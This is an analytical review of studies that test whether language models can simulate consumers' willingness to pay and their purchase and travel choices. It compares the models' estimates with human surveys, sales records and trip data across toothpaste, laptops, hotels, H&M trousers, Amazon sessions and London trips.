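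Brand and colleagues concentrated on features because product pages and reviews rarely state what a feature is worth to a buyer. This only partly prevents a model from repeating prices in its training data. Shops sell the same laptop with different amounts of storage, so a model can also learn the usual price of an upgrade.

Researchers tried three ways of valuing a feature. The first was to ask directly how much more the customer would pay for Colgate with fluoride than for Colgate without it. The second was to compare two demand curves. Against a rival brand, Colgate was chosen 9% of the time both at $3.00 without fluoride and at $4.19 with it, so fluoride was worth $1.19. The third was a conjoint study.

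### The pilot and its human benchmark

The pilot took place in March 2023 with text-davinci-003, then the most recent GPT model. The prompt described a customer with the median American income who passes the toothpaste aisle, sees one Colgate and one Crest, and can buy one or neither. Each toothpaste cost $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99 and came with or without fluoride, which makes 36 pairs. The model answered 300 times for each pair.

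The human figures come from *Debunking Misinformation About Consumer Products* (Fong, Guo and Rao, 2022), which studied how false claims about ingredients affect purchases. In 2020, online participants saw ten sets of three products and chose one product or none from each set. Each had a 1-in-20 chance of winning $10, part of which paid for a product they had chosen, at the price shown. The choices are revealed preferences, although the stakes were small and the money came from the experimenters. The benchmark uses only the participants who saw neither a false claim nor a correction, 401 people for toothpaste and 155 for deodorant.

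| Method | Fluoride in toothpaste | No aluminium in deodorant |
|---|---|---|
| Model, direct question (average) | $1.20 | $1.30 |
| Model, two demand curves | $1.19 | $1.26 |
| Model, conjoint study | $3.40 | $0.91 |
| People, conjoint study with real purchases | $3.27 | $1.97 |

Brand and colleagues judged the conjoint method superior and used it from then on. Its estimate for fluoride was much closer to the human figure, but the other two methods came closer on aluminium. Without the human figures, a researcher would not have known whether to report fluoride as worth $1.20 or $3.40.

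The coefficients are more informative than the dollar values because they separate the response to a feature from the response to price. For toothpaste, the model's fluoride coefficient was 1.647 and its price coefficient was −0.484 per dollar, compared with 1.426 and −0.436 for people. The model therefore matched people on price sensitivity in log-odds as well as on willingness to pay. For deodorant, most of the model's error in willingness to pay came from the response to price, since its aluminium coefficient was only 16% smaller in magnitude than people's but its price coefficient was 67% larger.

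Brand and colleagues describe both estimates as within 50% of the human ones, but the $0.91 for aluminium is 54% below the human estimate of $1.97. The $0.91 matches a version of the logit model that lets tastes vary. The plain logit model, which gives $3.40 for fluoride, gives $0.99 for aluminium, just within 50% of the human estimate.

People's willingness to pay for a feature can change with their beliefs about it. In Fong and colleagues' experiment, one misleading social media post lowered what people would pay for fluoride by $1.37, or 42%. People also disliked aluminium partly because they believed it was harmful, which the scientific evidence doesn't support. A model's predictions have to reflect how many shoppers hold such beliefs, and the amount people write about a belief may be a poor guide to how many hold it.

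### How well the benchmark matches the market

Brand and colleagues give this benchmark particular weight because, they write, Fong and colleagues showed that their own estimates and market shares matched real market outcomes. Fong and colleagues do compare their estimates with shop prices from November 2020, using one brand in each category.

| Feature | Value in the experiment | Price difference in shops |
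|---|---|---|
| Deodorant without aluminium | $1.97 | $2.60 |
| Toothpaste with fluoride | $3.27 | $1.28 |
| Twelve nutrition shakes without genetically modified ingredients | $3.60 | $6.06 |

In all three categories, the version that people preferred cost more. The experimental values match the price differences less closely in size. For fluoride, the experimental value is two and a half times the price difference.

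Average willingness to pay doesn't have to match the price difference in shops, which also reflects production costs and competition. A shopper who pays $2.60 extra for deodorant without aluminium must value its absence at $2.60 or more, while one who buys the ordinary version may value it at nothing. The average across both kinds of shopper could be $1.97. The shop prices therefore support the direction of people's preferences but provide little evidence about whether the dollar values are right.

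Another weakness of the fluoride figure is that toothpaste prices in the experiment differed by at most $2.00, so nobody had the chance to pay $3.27 extra for fluoride. The estimate therefore depends on the logit model's assumption that each additional dollar matters as much as the last. Most of the extreme values that language models have produced depend on this assumption even more.

### Where GPT-3.5 Turbo went wrong

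For the main studies, Brand and colleagues ran five new surveys in April 2024, each with about 300 Americans. For each of 12 pairs of products, participants chose the one they preferred and said whether they would buy it. They didn't pay for or receive any of the products, so these benchmarks are stated preferences. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered nearly identical questions about every possible pair.

The model's value for fluoride changed each time the study did.

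| Study | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, text-davinci-003 | $3.27 | $3.40 |
| Pilot repeated with GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | $4.42 |
| The same, without the customer's income | – | $4.95 |
| New study, with three flavours | $2.60 | $8.20 |
| New study, with five flavours | $2.90 | $9.30 |

Adding flavours to the products hardly affected the human estimate, but the model's nearly doubled. Brand and colleagues attribute the increase to the longer product descriptions and to the new design, which also included pairs from the same brand. The close match in the pilot therefore says little about how the model would value fluoride in the next study. (Hypothetical bias would normally make the new human figures higher than the paid one, but they are lower. The surveys differed in several ways, so this isn't evidence against the bias.)

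The model did better on laptop storage and memory, where its values were between 64% and 90% of the human ones. However, it preferred Microsoft's Surface to Apple's MacBook, while people preferred the MacBook, and it valued a 13-inch screen above a 15-inch one.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates were less accurate for new features. Brand and colleagues tested a hypothetical laptop with a built-in projector. The model's choices implied a willingness to pay $1,074 for the projector, about three times the human figure and more than the roughly $1,000 they implied for a basic Surface laptop without it. The estimate used almost 3.5 million answers, and more would not have helped, since a random 1% of them gave $1,075.

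GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, valued the projector at about $333, close to the human figure, with no extra training. Its answers also favored the larger screen. But newer or larger models were not always closer to the human results. In the ordinary laptop study, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overstated the appeal of the MacBook far more than either OpenAI model, and the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, undervalued most features.

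In the toothpaste study, people disliked pancake flavour so much that its estimated value in the logit model was about −$7.00 relative to mint, though the toothpastes cost at most $2.99. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers favoured pancake over mint. The prompt included a notice that some toothpastes came in new flavours, and in one sample answer the simulated customer wanted to try them and refused both of the conventional toothpastes on offer. The human participants read the same notice but still disliked pancake.

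The phrasing of the final question affected how many simulated customers bought nothing. When Brand and colleagues asked "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?", only a handful of simulated customers declined both laptops. Many more did when the question was "Did you purchase a laptop? If so, which one?" In both prompts, the researchers had already stated that the customer could leave without a laptop. Among the customers who bought one, each laptop's share of purchases was similar under both wordings.

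The logit model predicts this if the wording changes only the appeal of buying nothing. The result also means that listing the outside option in a prompt isn't enough to get a believable share of people who choose it.

Brand and colleagues have since become more cautious. In their October 2025 abstract, they called the models' values "realistic and comparable" to human ones. In their April 2026 revision, they describe the values as sometimes comparable but "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed", and they recommend using language models to supplement human studies, not replace them. The results above fit the later description better.

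### Rich and poor customers

Companies usually want to know what particular groups of customers would pay. Brand and colleagues added a household income to the laptop prompts and compared the answers with those of participants in the same income bracket.

| Household income | People who bought nothing | Simulated customers who bought nothing | Value of 1GB of memory, people | Value of 1GB of memory, model |
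|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 49% | 95% | $17.80 | −$4.40 |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 50% | 34% | $26.50 | $2.50 |
| $75,000 to $150,000 | 52% | 19% | $22.10 | $22.90 |
| Over $150,000 | 47% | 34% | $19.40 | $99.60 |

Income made almost no difference to whether people bought a laptop in this survey, but GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted that poorer customers would hardly ever buy one. For the richest group, its price coefficient was positive, meaning that a higher price made a purchase more likely. The formula for willingness to pay assumes the opposite, so the $99.60 it gives can't be read as an amount that anyone would pay.

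These errors almost cancel out in the average. When the four simulated groups are weighted by their size in the human survey, 51% of simulated customers buy nothing, compared with 50% of the people surveyed. A company could still conclude from the simulation that it had almost no market among households earning under $50,000.

The answers for different groups also contradict each other. When the prompt gave only the customer's gender, 9% of simulated men and 26% of simulated women bought nothing. When it gave only whether the customer had a college degree, 46% of those with a degree and 55% of those without bought nothing. No population could fit both results, because the overall share buying nothing would have to be between 9% and 26% according to the first and between 46% and 55% according to the second. Mentioning education at all seems to have made the simulated customers more reluctant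 to buy.

The model correctly predicted the direction of some differences between groups. In both the human data and the simulation, richer participants, women and Democrats valued the MacBook more highly than poorer participants, men and Republicans did. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was much too large, at $625 compared with $72 among people. Some human groups were small, and the values for the richest, which had only about 40 members, are uncertain. But sampling error can't explain the gap between 49% and 95% in the poorest group, which had about 100.

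### What fine-tuning repaired

Brand and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on their human surveys. Each survey provided about 3,600 training examples, each containing the two products, the option of buying neither and the participant's choice. They trained the model on one survey and tested it on another with different participants.

Training on data about ordinary toothpaste lowered the value of fluoride to roughly the human level. It also turned the values of the two new flavours, cucumber and pancake, from positive to negative, although neither was in the training data. The estimate for cucumber came within 30% of the human one. The estimate for pancake fell only to −$2.40, not as low as the human one, but a negative value would still be enough for a manufacturer to decide against the flavour. Training on data about ordinary laptops brought the value of the projector close to the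 human figure and turned the value of the MacBook from negative to positive. The model still wrongly gave smaller screens a higher value, even though screen size was in the training data.

These are real improvements, but the model may have learned less about new features than they suggest. The toothpaste survey contained mint, cinnamon and strawberry, and people preferred mint. A model that learned only that people dislike everything except mint would also have predicted that they dislike cucumber and pancake. Similarly, the model could have learned from the laptop survey that people pay tens or hundreds of dollars for a feature, not thousands. A flavour that people like better than mint would be a harder test.

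The improvement didn't extend to a new category. After the model was trained on laptops, its values for the brand, storage and memory of tablets moved further from the human ones, and its value for screen size took the wrong sign. Brand and colleagues suggest this was partly because the feature ranges differed, since the best tablet memory and storage were no better than the worst for a laptop. The share of customers who bought nothing did move closer to the human share, so training seems to have transferred a general reluctance to buy but not the value of particular features.

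Fine-tuning also failed to reproduce the differences between groups, even when the training examples stated each participant's income and gender. The model exaggerated these differences before fine-tuning and showed almost none afterward. In the projector survey, men valued the MacBook at $50 less than the Surface, while women valued it at $249 more. The fine-tuned model estimated $45 more for men and $57 more for women. In every income group, between 48% and 49% of its simulated customers bought nothing.

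Including incomes and genders in the training examples also made the projector estimate worse. The model's estimates were $169 to $196 in every group, while men in the survey valued the projector at $288 and women at $351. The close match from the simpler version therefore depended on a detail of the training examples that shouldn't have mattered. Brand and colleagues suggest that a company may need a separate fine-tuned model for each group of customers. That would require surveying each group, which would eliminate much of the saving from simulation.

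### The price of an hour on the road

Transport planners use the value of travel time, the amount people would pay to save an hour, to decide whether a new road or toll lane is worth its cost. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (Yan, Liu and Yin, 2025) estimated this value for GPT-4o.

In a survey that Calfee and colleagues published in 2001, drivers ranked 13 imaginary routes that differed in toll, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. GPT-4o ranked the same routes 60 times for each combination of income, sex, age, education and purpose of travel. The human benchmark is a stated preference, since no one drove the routes or paid the tolls.

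GPT-4o valued an hour at $7.92 on average. The human estimates, adjusted for inflation, run from $6.02 to $10.56. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model's trade-off between time and money is similar to people's.

Their other results cast doubt on this. They repeated the experiment with higher tolls and the same travel times, which raised the average price of an hour saved from $6.60 to as much as $48.50. Their regressions can be used to calculate the value of time for one kind of traveller, here a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip.

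| Average price of an hour saved on the routes offered | GPT-4o's value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

The traveller's value of time is close to the price of saving time on the routes offered. With the same job and wage, she would pay about $2.70 to save 20 minutes when tolls are low and $14.30 when they are high. A model would produce this pattern if it ranked each route by how cheap and fast it was compared with the others on the list, without using a fixed value of time.

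The match with people therefore depends heavily on the tolls in the original survey, where an hour cost $6.60 on average. The comparison is also uneven, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the human values for inflation but gave GPT-4o the original tolls. The model's value would have been higher with tolls at present-day prices.

Higher price ratios may raise human estimates too. Yan and colleagues cite research that found this effect, and they treat it as a further similarity between GPT-4o and people. But the similarity depends on how large the effect is in people. Giving drivers the more expensive lists would show whether the value they place on an hour also rises fivefold.

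GPT-4o responded too weakly to income, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had responded too strongly in the laptop study. When the wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value of an hour rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. With every set of tolls, a 10% higher wage raised that value by less than 3%, a smaller increase than people show. The two studies differ in model, product and question, so they don't show that newer models have stopped exaggerating the effect of income.

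### Hotel rooms and a model from 2026

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. As in Kireyev's hotel experiment, each model acted as an assistant booking a room for a user. It had to choose one room from each of 240 pairs and could not reject both. The human willingness-to-pay values come from a choice survey about a hotel in Hong Kong by Masiero and colleagues (2015), so they are based on stated preferences too. Reusens and colleagues use them only as a scale for interpreting the models' choices.

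| Feature (values in Hong Kong dollars) | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

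Gemini's values were closest to people's on almost every feature except the view. All three models still valued club access most, whereas people valued the view most. The prompt may have contributed by describing the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails at length and the view in only a few words. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the club's description, Llama's value for club access fell from 1,874 to 864. A hotel could exploit this by writing more about the features it wants a booking assistant to give more weight to.

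Gemini was extremely sensitive to price, even though the values it placed on features were the closest to people's. Its coefficients imply that, between two otherwise equally attractive rooms, one that costs HK$100 (about US$13) more would get only 9% of bookings, compared with 37% for GPT-4o and 45% for Llama. Part of this sensitivity comes from running the models at a temperature of zero. Anyone who used Gemini's choices to set room prices would greatly overestimate how many bookings a small increase would lose.

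Descriptions of the user had an even stronger effect. For a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always booked the cheaper room, so its choices showed no willingness to pay for any feature. For a business traveller, its choices implied a willingness to pay HK$92,562 for club access, about 180 times the value for real business guests, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate was so high because the formula divides by the effect of price, which was close to zero in these choices.

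Real guests differed much less, with business travellers valuing club access only 25% more than leisure travellers did. But the personas included more than the purpose of the trip. The student wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", while the business traveller's company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. An assistant that ignores price for that business traveller is arguably following its instructions. A prompt that mentioned only a business trip or a holiday would be a fairer test of whether a 2026 model still exaggerates the differences between customers.

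## Predictions against recorded purchases and trips

The willingness-to-pay studies compared models mostly with surveys in which nobody paid. Shops, websites and transport agencies hold records of how people spent their own money and time, and a few research groups have tested language models against them. These tests come closer to measuring revealed preference, but many of the records omit people who bought nothing.

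### The argument for testing on behaviour

Kutzner and colleagues argue that researchers usually validate simulated respondents against the wrong data. Companies commission simulations to learn who will buy a heat pump or switch to a new electricity tariff, but researchers check the simulated answers against surveys. For example, in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) compared simulated answers with 57 surveys about personal care products and found that they reached 90% of the reliability of people's own repeated answers. The surveys asked about purchase intent, so the result doesn't show how well the products sold.

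Kutzner and colleagues' framework evaluates forecasts mainly against what people did, preferably in ordinary life. To help find the cause of a bad forecast, researchers also check whether the simulated answers match human answers on average, vary as much, react similarly to question wording and order, and show the same correlations between questions. They compare the effects of experiments separately. A simulated respondent can also be too consistent, since one that never reacts to the context of a question won't react to a new message either.

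Kutzner and colleagues give the example of a tariff that encourages people to charge electric cars when renewable power is plentiful. Researchers would compare the predicted charging times with meter readings separately for each type of household, using only readings that played no part in building the simulation. The predictions would have to be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as the average for each demographic group, and not just better than chance.

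Four of the paper's seven authors are founders or employees of Artificial Societies, a company that develops simulated audiences, and the company paid for the other three authors' time. The paper discloses this, and its own checklist includes such disclosures. The paper's call for stricter tests doesn't obviously favour the company, whose first set of published tests covers the four diagnostic checks but not behaviour.

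Kutzner and colleagues' claim about earlier research is less secure, because several studies had already gone beyond laboratory tasks and economic games when their paper appeared in September 2026. They write that, to their knowledge, researchers have validated simulated samples on behaviour only in those two settings. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with Amazon customers. *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour* (Alsaleh and Farooq, 2025) used records of trips in London. *MALLES* (2026) tested a simulator on 1,000 combinations of customer, product and quantity from a company's sales data. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, June 2026) forecast sales at the clothing chain H&M.

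A narrower version of the claim may still hold. Kutzner and colleagues define a persona as something that answers questions, which would exclude a model that clicks through a website. They also require accurate forecasts within each group of customers, but the main results for Amazon, London and H&M are averages over everyone. The H&M forecasts, however, do come from personas answering questions, and Huang and Wang checked them against real sales.

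### From 50 personas to a day's sales

Huang and Wang started with online purchases of trousers from September 2018 to September 2019. From the products that had sold at five or more different prices, they took the 100 with the most sales. They counted daily purchases for each product at each price. H&M had disguised its prices by putting them on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and Wang multiplied these by 590, as someone had suggested on an online forum, so the dollar prices in their prompts are approximate.

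The researchers then grouped customers by age, how often they bought, what they usually paid and which type of product they bought most. The 50 largest groups became personas. For each persona, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, was given a product's picture, its description and a list of prices, and it estimated the probability of a purchase at each price.

In one example, the customer was 25 to 34 years old, made one to six purchases a month and usually paid $19 to $23. The model gave a 95% chance that this customer would buy a pair of light blue skinny jeans at $11.99 and a 64% chance at $19.99. These figures are far too high as forecasts for everyone who sees the jeans in an online shop, because someone who buys at most six things a month can't buy most of the trousers on offer.

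Huang and Wang lowered the forecasts by adding a 51st persona that never buys anything. The chance that a random shopper buys is a weighted average:

purchase probability = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₅₀q₅₀ + w₅₁ × 0

Here q₁ is the model's answer for the first persona and w₁ is that persona's share of the shoppers who see the product. The weights add up to 1. If N shoppers see the product and decide independently, the number of sales follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Huang and Wang chose the weights and N that made the recorded sales most probable. They tried four values of N between 100 and 250 and used the same N for all products and days.

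A second version of the simulator also corrected the model's answers:

T(q) = sigmoid(a + b·logit(q))

The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, and the sigmoid function reverses this. The number a shifts all the log-odds up or down by the same amount, which corrects the general level. The number b stretches or shrinks the differences between them. When b is below 1, the predictions move closer together, so the forecast changes less with price. Huang and Wang require b to be positive, so the correction never changes which of two offers has the higher predicted chance of selling.

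The table applies some invented corrections to GPT-5-mini's answers about the jeans.

| | $11.99 | $15.99 | $19.99 | Change from lowest to highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's answers | 95% | 80% | 64% | −33% |
| 90% of shoppers never buy | 9.5% | 8.0% | 6.4% | −33% |
| a = −4, b = 1 | 25.8% | 6.8% | 3.2% | −88% |
| a = −4, b = 0.5 | 7.4% | 3.5% | 2.4% | −68% |

Adding shoppers who never buy divides every purchase probability by the same number, so the percentage change in sales stays the same. Lowering a has a different effect because it subtracts the same amount from the log-odds at each price. This would exactly undo the constant shift caused by missing non-buyers in the earlier example of online posts, but adding the 51st persona would not.

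Sales records can't fully separate these corrections. A hundred shoppers who each buy with a probability of 2% produce almost the same pattern of daily sales as 200 who each buy with a probability of 1%. Low sales could be explained by shoppers who never buy, a lower value of a, or a smaller N. Huang and Wang report no fitted values for a, b, N or the weights. Even a fitted value of a would not measure how much GPT-5-mini overestimates demand unless someone had counted the shoppers.

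### Days on which nothing sold

H&M's data include only purchases. If nobody bought a product on a given day, the data have no row for it that day, so they are missing both the zero sales and the price at which it didn't sell.

Ignoring the missing days makes demand look higher and less sensitive to price. Suppose 100 shoppers see a product each day, and each has a 2% chance of buying it at a low price and a 1% chance at a high price.

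| | Low price | High price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sales, all days | 2.00 | 1.00 | −50% |
| Days with no sales | 13% | 37% | |
| Average sales, recorded days | 2.31 | 1.58 | −32% |

To allow for this, Huang and Wang asked how probable each sales figure was on a day when at least one shopper bought the product:

P(d sales, given at least one) = P(d sales) / [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The term (1 − q)^N is the chance that all N shoppers decline, so the chance of at least one sale is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Dividing by this second quantity makes the probabilities of the recorded outcomes add up to 1. The fitted model can then recover the 2% and 1% from the recorded days alone.

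This correction works if the binomial distribution describes demand well. It estimates the missing days from the distribution of sales on the recorded days, so it can be wrong if more people visit the shop at weekends or if a product spends a week on the home page. Using a single N for all products and days makes such errors likely.

### How accurate the H&M forecasts were

Huang and Wang fitted the simulator on 60 products and tested it on the other 40, repeating this with ten random splits. They compared it with two models that did not use GPT-5-mini's answers. One used numerical summaries of each product's picture and text, together with the personas and the price. The other, a linear regression, used only the product summaries and the price.

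| Forecast | Average error in daily sales | Error of the whole distribution (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a and b | 1.38 | 0.94 |
| Simulator without a and b | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Product summaries with personas | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 1.46 | 1.19 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the probabilities a forecast gives to possible sales figures with the actual figure. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

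The simulator with a and b did best, but its average error was only about 4% lower than that of the model with product summaries and personas. Without the correction, GPT-5-mini's answers predicted sales no better than that model did, even though Huang and Wang had already fitted the persona weights to sales. Huang and Wang don't report error bars for these differences or include a forecast that always gives the average recorded sales, so it's hard to know how much of the predictable variation any of these models captured.

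The forecasts were also poorly calibrated. If a forecast distribution is right, sales should fall in its lowest quarter 25% of the time, in its lower half 50% of the time, and so on. The best simulator was off by about 30 percentage points at the worst point. Huang and Wang propose using the simulator to avoid prices with a high risk of low revenue, which depends on accurate probabilities.

They also report that about 73 sales observations were enough to find prices that earned over 90% of the best possible expected revenue. But the "true" demand in this test came from their own fitted simulator, because nobody knows what H&M would have sold at other prices. The test shows that the method can learn demand quickly when demand follows its assumptions, but it provides no evidence about how much revenue H&M would have earned.

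### Supermarket baskets

Kim and colleagues compared simulated shoppers with several sets of supermarket and grocery records. Two of the three authors work for the company Intellicia, and the third developed the virtual store used in the tests. The main data come from The Complete Journey, a panel of American households. The researchers built personas from data for weeks 1 to 39 and checked the simulated baskets against purchases in weeks 40 to 53, for two panels of 150 households.

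On average, a product category in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of the household's later trips. For a basket copied from one of the household's earlier trips, the figure was 28.8%. This is a good result for a simulation but weak evidence about the language models, because each persona included the household's past purchase rates and usual products. A simple list drawn from those rates, without a language model, matched the mix of categories about as well.

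In a harder test, the models received only the average purchase rates for each household's age group and a description of the household's income, children, size and marital status. The simulated differences between demographic groups correlated at 0.30 and 0.25 with the real ones, compared with 0.13 for a regression trained on 383 other households. The predictions evidently reflected some real differences in how these groups shop, but a correlation of 0.30 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

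Kim and colleagues also simulated shoppers in two countries without fitting anything to local data. In Russia, the models predicted higher alcohol purchases by men and middle-aged customers, with a correlation of 0.56 across 12 groups. In Taiwan, customers who lived far from the shop bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby, and the models predicted 1.30. People often describe such patterns or can work them out, so a model could learn them from text that doesn't include purchases people decided against.

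The price test was less demanding because very different forecasts would have fallen between its two benchmarks. When half the products changed price by 20%, the simulated shoppers had a price elasticity of −1.09. Kim and colleagues compare this with −0.70 for Walmart items and the published average of −2.62.

The simulator also used a formula to convert a shopper's interest into a chance of purchase. After processing a shelf, the model rated the shopper's interest in one product from 0 to 10. A rating of 10 meant a 50% chance of purchase at eye level and 27.5% on the bottom shelf. The formula therefore partly determined how often shoppers left such products behind.

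The models' choices between individual products were less reliable than their choices between categories. In a controlled version of the task, labelling a product with the letter A raised the odds that a model would choose it by a factor of 2.3 to 8.8. The models also preferred products near the top of the picture much more than people do. Kim and colleagues varied the positions of products and labels to estimate both effects, then subtracted them from the log-odds of each choice. Without this correction, a researcher could interpret a model's preference for a letter or position as demand for the product.

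### Predicting the next click

Lu and colleagues tested a much more detailed kind of prediction. They collected 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, containing 230,965 actions, from 3,526 users who had volunteered for a trial feature. Shoppers ended 4,432 of the sessions with a purchase and the other 27,433 by closing the browser window.

At each step, a language model received a simplified text version of the current page and everything the shopper had done so far in the session. It predicted whether the shopper would click, search or leave. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's actual action exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed.

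DeepSeek-R1, the best model that relied on prompting alone, predicted 11.86% of shoppers' actions correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 17.26% after fine-tuning on sessions with added explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these explanations afterwards because the shoppers' actual reasons were unknown. The most recent model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models may do better.

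These percentages don't measure how well a model knows what people want. One shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected it to "tee connector". The fine-tuned model predicted this correction, which shows knowledge of how people use a search box. A model could also know exactly which product someone prefers and still fail to predict the order in which they look at the alternatives. Some errors are unavoidable, since even the same shopper might not repeat the same clicks.

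The last action of a session is closer to a choice in the economic sense. Lu and colleagues scored predictions of purchases with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The models were scored on a combination of precision, the share of predicted purchases that happened, and recall, the share of actual purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.01% and the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 33.86%. The Qwen model's score could mean, for example, that about a third of its predicted purchases happened and that it predicted about a third of the actual purchases.

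Purchases ended 13.9% of all sessions. If the test sessions had the same share of purchases, predicting a purchase every time would give a precision of 13.9%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 24.4%. None of the models that relied on prompting alone beat that F1. The fine-tuned Qwen model did, so it had learned something that distinguishes buyers from people about to leave.

Predicting the last step of a shopping session is a narrower task than predicting demand. The model knew the shopper's real actions up to that step, and someone who has compared sizes and read the delivery terms may already be close to buying. Lu and colleagues didn't vary prices or remove products, so the scores don't show how the shopper would have reacted to a different offer. A shopper who closed the window may have bought the product the next day or from another shop.

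Models without fine-tuning bought too often, continued sessions that people had abandoned, and used filters too much. They rarely revised a search, whereas people searched 2.82 times per session on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers optimise models for completing tasks, and in popular tests of shopping agents the task is to make a purchase.

Training text that leaves out people who don't buy could produce the same error. A prompt that hid the option of not buying is a less likely cause, because the models could end a session at any step. Another possible cause, described by Kutzner and colleagues, is that people often fail to take up an offer because they don't know about it or can't manage the process, and models trained to be helpful are poor at imitating such difficulties. Fine-tuning would reduce the error whichever of these was the cause, so the improvement doesn't show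 which one it was.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller dataset with 51 users. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 21.28% of actions and the fine-tuned Qwen model 35.14%, so training on real behaviour helped on this dataset too.

In a related experiment, the result depended heavily on what counted as a match. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to complete two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They then built a simulated copy of each participant to repeat the tasks. The copies predicted whether participants would buy something with an F1 of 0.9, but a copy and its participant chose the same product only about 2% of the time. The F1 may be high largely because people usually buy something when a researcher has asked them to shop. If 82% of the participants' sessions ended in a purchase, always predicting a purchase would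 also give an F1 of 0.9.

### Trips people took and trips they imagined

Transport researchers have long used choice models to predict whether people will drive, walk or take a train. Their datasets include both actual and hypothetical trips, and results for the two are easy to mix up.

The London data come from a household travel survey in which people reported their trips. They cover 81,086 trips made by 31,954 residents between 2012 and 2015, on foot, by bicycle, by public transport or by car (*Enhancing Travel Choice Modeling with Large Language Models*, 2024). Swissmetro, another widely used dataset, comes from a stated-preference survey in which respondents chose between a train, a car and a proposed underground magnetic train (*Large Language Models for Travel Behavior Prediction*, 2023). A third dataset, Optima, is also Swiss but covers journeys that people actually made.

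Alsaleh and Farooq tested 11 small open models on the London trips, on Swissmetro and on a survey about Brightwater, a new development near Toronto. Future residents of Brightwater said how they would travel to nearby places in different seasons and weather. The models predicted 200 choices from each dataset with no examples, five random examples of other choices, or five examples from similar travellers and trips.

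| Highest average score among the models | London, actual trips | Swissmetro, hypothetical | Brightwater, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.576 | 0.542 | 0.345 |
| Five random examples | 0.661 | 0.574 | 0.405 |
| Five similar examples | 0.639 | 0.619 | 0.462 |

The scores are F1 scores averaged over the means of transport, with more weight for the common ones. They were highest for the actual trips, whereas models that mainly learned what people say would be expected to score higher on stated choices. But the datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether actual choices are easier to predict. Brightwater had about ten means of transport, some rare, and Alsaleh and Farooq note that the costs and travel times in London separate the main choice clearly from the others. A fair comparison would need the same travellers to report both what they would do and what they did.

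Giving Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, five random trips by other Londoners as examples raised its score by 56% to 0.661. Choosing examples from similar people gave no further improvement. The random examples could have contained little information about any particular traveller, so they probably corrected something general, such as the model's estimate of how often Londoners drive.

The best-known result from Alsaleh and Farooq's study covers only hypothetical choices. Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned on the Swissmetro dataset, scored 0.6845. Earlier studies, which may have tested different choices, reported 0.676 for a neural network, 0.646 for a random forest and 0.639 for a logit model. With 200 test choices, sampling error is about 0.03, so the advantage over the neural network could easily be chance. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025)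 reports an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 was competitive with standard methods without any training data, but that finding is also for Swissmetro's hypothetical choices.

Scores for individual trips can also hide errors in the totals. As with the gambles, a model that always predicts the majority choice can be right about most people and still get the share of each choice wrong. Alsaleh and Farooq found that models with confident individual predictions tended to underestimate the less common choices. A transport planner who needs to know how many buses to run should therefore prefer a model that gets the shares right.

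### What field records leave out

Kutzner and colleagues call behaviour the least bad criterion and point out that the systems that produce administrative records also shape them. A model's prediction can therefore differ from a record because the record is incomplete.

Records of purchases and trips usually leave out the options that people had but didn't take. This is true even of household scanner panels, which are among the most detailed purchase records. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) describes one, the ACNielsen Homescan panel, which records the price and quantity of each barcode that a household buys in all the shops it uses. It has no prices for the products the household didn't buy, so those have to come from elsewhere. The London data are unusual because they list the other ways each traveller could have gone. Researchers had to reconstruct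 these options, and if they mistakenly included a bus that wasn't running, a traveller's decision to drive would look like a preference for cars.

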